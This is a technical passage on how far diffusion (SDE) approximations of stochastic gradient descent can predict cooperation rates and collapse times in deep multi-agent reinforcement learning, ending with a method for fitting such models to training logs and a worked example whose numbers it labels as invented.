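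To test for equilibrium, researchers can save the network's parameters at regular intervals and plot the mean squared distance between two saved copies against the time between them. In equilibrium, the curve levels off. If it is still rising at the end of training, the parameters have no stationary distribution on that timescale, so using one to calculate the long-run share of time spent in an outcome is meaningless for these runs. It may still be possible to measure how long an outcome lasts.

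### More parameters, larger errors

Proofs that the diffusion approximation stays close to the learning dynamics give error bounds containing a constant that can depend on the network, including its number of parameters. A bound may therefore be useless for a network with ten million parameters even if it is useful for one with ten.

If the diffusion's variance is 1% too small in each of P independent directions, the average total squared distance from the minimum that it predicts is too small by about 0.007√P standard deviations, which is 0.07 for 100 parameters and 7 for a million. The approximation can therefore describe each parameter well while assigning most of its probability to regions that the network almost never visits.

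For convex losses with maximum curvature λ, Li, Shen and colleagues bound the error at order αλ for the standard diffusion and α²λ² for the corrected one, uniformly over time. At the edge of stability, αλ is about 2, so neither bound guarantees a small error.

Li, Malladi and Arora's experiments are the best evidence that a network's size alone need not make the diffusion's predictions wrong, since common image classifiers reached nearly the same test accuracy under SGD and the diffusion. The diffusion can still mispredict other quantities in the same network. Schmid and Murray cite work in which simulated diffusions did not settle at the same sharpness as SGD.

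The SVAG test is therefore most useful when applied to the quantity one wants to predict. If the time until collapse changes as *l* increases from 1, the diffusion does not predict that time accurately, and repeating the test with wider networks shows whether the error grows with width. Networks with normalisation layers also allow a quicker check, because the diffusion fails unless the average gradient at equilibrium is small compared with its batch noise. The success of the linear scaling rule does not show that the diffusion is accurate, since Li, Malladi and Arora found a case where the rule always works even though the diffusion always fails.

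### Adaptive optimisers

Many networks learn with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. If noise dominates the gradient, this estimate is about σ/√B, where σ is the standard deviation of a single example's gradient. Each update then has a mean proportional to α√B and a noise variance proportional to α². The ratio of noise variance to drift therefore scales as α/√B instead of α/B, so quadrupling the batch size only halves it.

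*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives separate diffusions for adaptive optimisers, along with a square-root scaling rule under which the learning rate α should double when the batch size quadruples. The paper adapts SVAG to test the new equations. Their state must include the optimiser's running averages as well as the network's parameters, because two networks with the same parameters but different averages will take different steps.

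The right equation can be hard to identify even for plain SGD. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives two diffusions for SGD with a rescaled learning rate and batch size, and warns that some models are more realistic than others. A simple experiment is to quadruple the batch size B and compare runs with the learning rate α doubled and quadrupled. If doubling α preserves the learning curve better, formulas with α/B do not apply. The square-root rule, under which α doubles when B quadruples, becomes doubtful when the average gradient is no longer small compared with its noise.

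### Which repairs keep a long-run distribution

Some finite-step theories describe only the average path. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) uses three coupled equations for the centre, direction and size of the swings at the edge of stability. The model reproduces the loss spikes and sharpness oscillations of a small vision transformer trained on the full data set, but simulating it takes about three times as much computation as the training. It also has no batch noise and therefore gives no distribution of outcomes. The same is true of Central Flow, an earlier model that follows the centre of the swings while keeping sharpness at or below 2/α.

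The equation of Li, Shen and colleagues describes SGD's whole distribution, using the Hessian to adjust both drift and noise. On a quadratic loss, it matches that distribution exactly if the noise and curvature have the same principal directions or if the learning rate α is small enough. However, its drift contains the logarithm of 1 − αλ, where λ is an eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it needs complex numbers when αλ exceeds 1.

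| Theory | What it describes | Long-run distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Marion | Average path at the edge of stability | None |
| Liao and colleagues | Sharpness and motion in the sharpest direction | For these two quantities only |
| Schmid and Murray | Mean and covariance across runs | Gaussian, around a single minimum |
| Li, Shen and colleagues | Full distribution of the parameters | Exact for some quadratic minima |
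| Corlouer and colleagues | Each component of a deep linear network | Yes, if layers are balanced and aligned |
| Gess and Heydecker | Probability and effect of loss spikes | None |

None of these theories gives a tested long-run ratio between two separate outcomes of a deep network. Their most usable results are local variances, which can replace the diffusion's variance when estimating how far a network fluctuates around one outcome. Estimating how often the network switches to another outcome requires knowing the shape of the loss and the noise along the whole route between the two.

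## Applying the approximation to deep multi-agent training

Most people who train agents want to know how often the agents will cooperate and for how long, and do not need to predict each network's parameters. If the cooperation rate followed a diffusion, the formulas for switching times and long-run shares could apply to it even where they fail for the parameters.

### When a summary can replace the parameters

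Let θ stand for all the parameters of all the agents, and let *u*(θ) be a summary of their behaviour, such as the cooperation rate. If the parameters follow stochastic gradient descent on a loss *L* with one example per update, a single update changes the summary with approximately

$$\text{mean } -\alpha\,\nabla u\cdot\nabla L+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(V\,\nabla^2u), \qquad \text{variance } \alpha^2\,\nabla u^{\top}V\,\nabla u$$

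where *V* is the covariance of the gradient noise. The second term of the mean is the Itô correction that pushed policy-gradient learners towards a cooperation probability of one half.

The summary follows its own diffusion only if both expressions depend on θ through *u* alone. Two groups of agents with the same cooperation rate must then have the same probabilities of future cooperation rates, regardless of how they reached it.

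This can fail even with two parameters. Take the loss (θ₁² + 10θ₂²)/2 and the summary *u* = θ₁² + θ₂². *u* equals 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the gradient term lowers it by 2α per update at (1, 0) and by 20α at (0, 1), so the value of *u* does not determine its drift. Tracking θ₁² and θ₂² separately solves the problem if the noise in the two directions is independent.

A cooperation rate can hide differences in the same way. Goll and colleagues' agents, for example, cooperated steadily while their estimates for defection slowly rose towards the point where cooperation collapses. Geng and colleagues describe agents that learn to choose among 100 fixed strategies for a repeated donation game. The population ends up cycling between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of its partner's last move, yet cooperation stays close to 100% throughout.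 Unconditional cooperators are much easier to exploit than generous tit-for-tat players, so a useful summary would also include how often agents cooperate after a defection.

If the hidden variables settle quickly, we can average over them, as the mean-field derivation averages over game states, and treat the summary as a diffusion over longer time steps. Each step must be long enough for the hidden variables to settle but short enough that the cooperation rate barely changes, and in some systems no step length satisfies both conditions.

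### Special models with a proved reduction

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, prove that a fixed set of summary statistics can describe how a very large model trains. They let the number of parameters grow while the learning rate typically shrinks. If the drift and noise of the statistics depend only on the statistics themselves in this limit, the statistics converge to the solution of a differential equation, which may include Wiener noise. They suggest starting with the quantity of interest and adding other statistics until this condition holds.

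The set of summaries can be large. In one of the paper's examples, a small two-layer network needs 22 summaries to describe how it learns a noisy version of XOR, a task that depends on whether exactly one of two features is present. From random starting weights, the network first reaches a poor classifier with probability 29/32, or about 91%, and this probability falls to zero as the second layer gets wider. A reduced model can therefore predict the share of runs that reach an outcome.

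In these examples, however, the equation has no noise while the summaries are changing substantially. Noise appears only very close to the resting points. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) also derives a noiseless limit at the main scale and studies fluctuations near resting points separately.

García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, obtain a similar result without letting the learning rate shrink to zero in their scaling. A diagonal linear network multiplies its parameters in pairs and uses the products as the weights of a linear model. A stochastic differential equation with 2*d* variables tracks the training of a network with *d* inputs. The equation has no fewer variables than the network has parameters, but quantities such as the loss and the average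 curvature stay close to a deterministic curve. Over any fixed multiple of *d* updates, the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√*d*.

If cooperation rates behaved like these summaries, they would become more predictable over a fixed training period as networks grew. Noise would cause fewer collapses, and most differences between runs would come from the starting parameters or from passing close to an unstable point. But the theorems apply to a training period that is fixed before the network grows, so they do not cover the much longer times that rare collapses may take to occur.

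These models also differ greatly from agents in a game. In both models, every update uses a fresh sample from a fixed distribution to lower one fixed loss. The proof for diagonal networks requires Gaussian inputs. Ben Arous and colleagues leave batches and reused data to later work, and their theorem requires summaries that change smoothly with the parameters, which excludes the cooperation rate of ε-greedy agents.

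### What learning opponents add

Agents generate their own training data, so the data change whenever their policies do. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) train one deep Q-network shared by 900 agents, who play a Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours on a grid. Each agent observes only its own last action and those of its neighbours, which gives 32 possible observations. If agents act independently of one another, all five observed actions are defections in only one observation in 100,000 when 90% of agents cooperate, but in 59% of observations when 10% cooperate. The network therefore gets almost no training on widespread defection until cooperation is already collapsing. This makes both drift and noise harder to derive, because values measured while agents cooperate may not apply during a collapse.

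Learning opponents also produce a drift that need not be the slope of any single function. Suppose two agents cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*, and each climbs the slope of its own expected reward, *J*₁ or *J*₂. A common function exists only if

$$\frac{\partial^2J_1}{\partial p\,\partial q}=\frac{\partial^2J_2}{\partial p\,\partial q}$$

In a symmetric one-round game, both sides of the condition equal R − S − T + P, so it holds. In Matching Pennies with rewards of 1 and −1, the two sides are 4 and −4, and the learners' strategies cycle. Memory and changing game states can also break the equality. Without a common function, we can no longer use barrier heights to calculate the long-run share or the switching time, and we have to find the most likely escape path numerically. Tracking a single summary variable avoids this problem because every one-dimensional drift is the slope of some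 function, but that variable must then contain all the relevant history.

When agents train on stored experience or against stored opponents, two groups with the same current policy can have different drifts because their histories differ. Weng and Lee's replay buffer holds 90,000 interactions, or the last 100 steps of all 900 agents. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) train language models against a mixture of the current model and its earlier versions. In a game where two agents propose how to split items, leaving out the earlier versions lowered the average reward from 111 to 83, about what greedy agents earn. Leaving them out made no clear difference in a second game, where agents also exchange messages.

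Reusing data also affects the noise. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine social-dilemma environments and trains agents mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates a policy several times on the same data while limiting how much the policy changes. Its settings for one environment, Clean Up, use each collection of data twice, over 1,000 gradient steps in total, so a run of 300 million time steps has over a million gradient steps but only about 1,170 separate data collections. If the policy barely changes between the two passes, treating the second pass as new data underestimates the noise variance by half.

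Separate value networks add hidden variables to the drift, because their estimates may be out of date. The earlier actor-critic equations avoid this only if the critic learns much faster than the actor, but Guo and colleagues list a single learning rate in their PPO settings, so their critic may not learn fast enough. Deep Q-learners often calculate their targets with an older copy of the network. Weng and Lee replace this copy only every 2,000 steps, so it retains past information for much longer than the replay buffer does. To average over its effect, the approximation would need time steps that each cover well over 2,000 training steps, but their 95,000 training steps contain only 47 intervals of 2,000.

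Schedules that change α or ε during a run undermine the calculation of long-run shares and switching times, because there is no stationary distribution while the settings change, and the collapse rate varies. Suppose the exponent in the time until collapse starts at 5 and grows in proportion to 1/α. If α falls linearly to zero, the expected number of collapses is about 13% of the number at constant α, and half of them happen in the first 8% of training. Guo and colleagues also lower α during training in their PPO settings.

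### How much deep training runs differ

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas, games in which cooperation requires a course of behaviour instead of a single choice. According to *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), they showed that independent learners converge to defection even when mutual cooperation would bring higher welfare. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues added an aversion to inequality to the agents' rewards.

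In more recent results, the variation between runs depends strongly on the rewards. Guo and colleagues trained agents that receive part of one another's rewards. In the table, agents with a sharing ratio of 0 care only about their own reward, and agents with a ratio of 1 value everyone's reward equally. The figures are mean returns with standard deviations; the published table does not give the number of runs.

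| Environment | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 1,780 ± 340 | 1,310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |

In Clean Up, agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Selfish agents fail in every run, so their results hardly vary. But at a ratio of 0.75, the standard deviation of returns is 31% of the mean. This variation does not measure cooperation alone, because returns also depend on how skilfully the agents collect apples.

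Weng and Lee ran 30 seeds per setting and found that average cooperation fell as exploration increased and as the payoffs favoured defection more strongly. Because the average falls smoothly, they conclude that the collapse is systematic rather than sporadic. But a smooth average can also come from runs that either cooperate or collapse completely, if the probability of collapse rises gradually. The results of individual runs would distinguish these cases.

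Piche and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning made language models greedy in all three games and all the model families they tried. Some models briefly earned more than greedy agents before cooperation collapsed. They then used Advantage Alignment, which favours actions that help the other agent if the learner has recently done well and actions that harm it if the learner has done badly. Most runs became cooperative, but two of eight seeds still ended in greedy play.

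The split between the two runs that failed and the six that didn't can explain almost all the reported variation. In the item-splitting game, the average reward was 109.8 with a standard deviation of 17.5, and greedy agents earned 82.5. If two runs earned 82.5 and the other six all earned the same higher amount, the standard deviation would be about 17. For the game with messages, the same calculation gives 8.7, compared with a reported 8.5. A diffusion around one average outcome would therefore be the wrong model. The failure rate is also uncertain, since two failures in eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 65%.

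Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate stationary distributions from logged training runs. They train independent deep Q-networks in four two-player games and a three-agent coordination task, with eight seeds for their main measurements. They discard the beginning of every run and pool the rest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with ε-greedy exploration, the learners converged to one of two fixed points. Pooling such runs gives a distribution with two peaks even if no run moves between them. The heights of the peaks then show the share of runs at each point, which may differ from the long-run share of time a learner spends there. Counting the switches within each run would show whether the pooled data represent shares of runs or shares of time.

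The final amount of exploration also changed the networks' long-run behaviour. In Matching Pennies, they settled at a fixed point when exploration ended at zero, but cycled when it ended at a small positive value. An estimate made at one level of exploration may therefore not apply at another.

### Estimating drift and noise from logs

No published study appears to compare a diffusion prediction with how long deep networks cooperate or how often they cooperate in the long run. Geng and colleagues tested their predictions on table-based learners. Rudd-Jones and colleagues leave a Fokker–Planck analysis of deep learners to future work, and Barfuss and colleagues list as an open question whether results from simplified learning equations transfer to large-scale training.

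An experimenter can still test the idea without deriving anything from the network, by fitting a diffusion to logged cooperation rates:

1. **Log the behaviour.** Keep α, B and exploration constant. Record the cooperation rate at regular intervals from a fixed number of actions, along with possible hidden variables, such as the critic's error and the rate of cooperation after a defection.
2. **Estimate the drift.** Group the logged points by cooperation rate. In each group, divide the average change over the next interval by the length of the interval.
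3. **Estimate the noise.** Plot the variance of the change against the time over which it occurs. For short times, the slope of the line estimates σ². The value at time zero comes from measurement error, because each rate is based on a limited number of actions.
4. **Test for memory.** Among points with the same current rate, compare the average next change after a rise with that after a fall. Also compare early points with late ones, and one run with another. Clear differences mean that the rate alone is not enough. Measurement error can imitate memory, so this test needs rates based on many actions.
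5. **Predict other runs.** Fit the model on some runs and use it to predict how many of the others will still be cooperating after a given time. Keep each run whole, because neighbouring points in the same run are not independent.

If the memory test fails, the experimenter can use longer intervals or add a second variable. With two variables, the fitted drift may no longer be the gradient of a function, so simulating the fitted model is easier than using a formula. Simulation can also reproduce the logging interval and the measurement error.

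The diffusion should also predict better than a simple extrapolation that assumes new runs will collapse at the same rate as the fitted runs. This extrapolation is hard to beat when the settings are unchanged and the fitted runs contain many collapses. The diffusion is more useful when collapses are rare or the new runs use a different batch size.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. An experimenter trains 40 groups and measures each group's cooperation rate 1,000 times, from 1,000 actions each time. The rate fluctuates around 0.8. Its average change between measurements is −0.0005 when the rate is 0.9, +0.0005 when it is 0.7 and +0.0010 when it is 0.6. The drift therefore moves the rate toward 0.8 by a fraction *a* = 0.005 of the remaining distance in each interval.

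The variance of the change is 0.00046 over one interval, 0.00102 over five and 0.00172 over ten. These points lie on a line with a slope of 0.00014, which is the estimate of σ². The line's intercept, 0.00032, equals the variance expected from measurement error, since two rates, each based on 1,000 actions, have a combined sampling variance of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2/1,000.

Suppose that the memory test finds no problem and that collapse means a fall in the true rate to 0.5, a distance of G = 0.3. The fitted model is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, so the integral from the Stag Hunt calculation applies, with

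$$U=\frac{G\sqrt a}{\sigma}=0.3\sqrt{\frac{0.005}{0.00014}}\approx1.79$$

The expected time until collapse is about 5,800 intervals. Leaving in the measurement error would wrongly lower this estimate to about 790.

If the mean time to collapse is 5,800 intervals, about six of the 40 groups should collapse during the logged period. An estimate based on six collapses has a standard error of about 40%. The diffusion estimate is only slightly better, with a standard error of about 30%, mainly because 40,000 intervals is only 200 times as long as the rate takes to return to 0.8.

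Changing the batch size B gives a much stricter test of the diffusion approximation. Suppose the experimenter doubles B and trains 40 new groups for the same number of updates. For plain stochastic gradient descent, the approximation predicts that σ² halves and *a* stays the same. For the Adam optimiser with noisy gradients, it predicts that *a* increases by a factor of √2 and σ² stays the same.

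| Prediction after doubling B | Mean time until collapse, in intervals | Expected collapses among 40 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Simple extrapolation | 5,800 | 6 |
| Diffusion, Adam | 13,000 | 3 |
| Diffusion, plain gradient descent | 96,000 | 0.4 |

Under the simple extrapolation, the probability that no group collapses is about 0.1%, so that outcome would be strong evidence against it. The probability is about 4% under the Adam prediction and 66% under the one for plain gradient descent.

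The prediction depends most on the drift and noise at low cooperation rates, where there is the least data. In this example, the rate is below 0.55 in less than 2% of the logged intervals. If the pull back towards 0.8 weakens there, collapse will come sooner than the straight-line fit predicts. Restarting training from saved states with low cooperation rates would provide more data in this range, as long as the hidden variables in those states have values that occur in real collapses.
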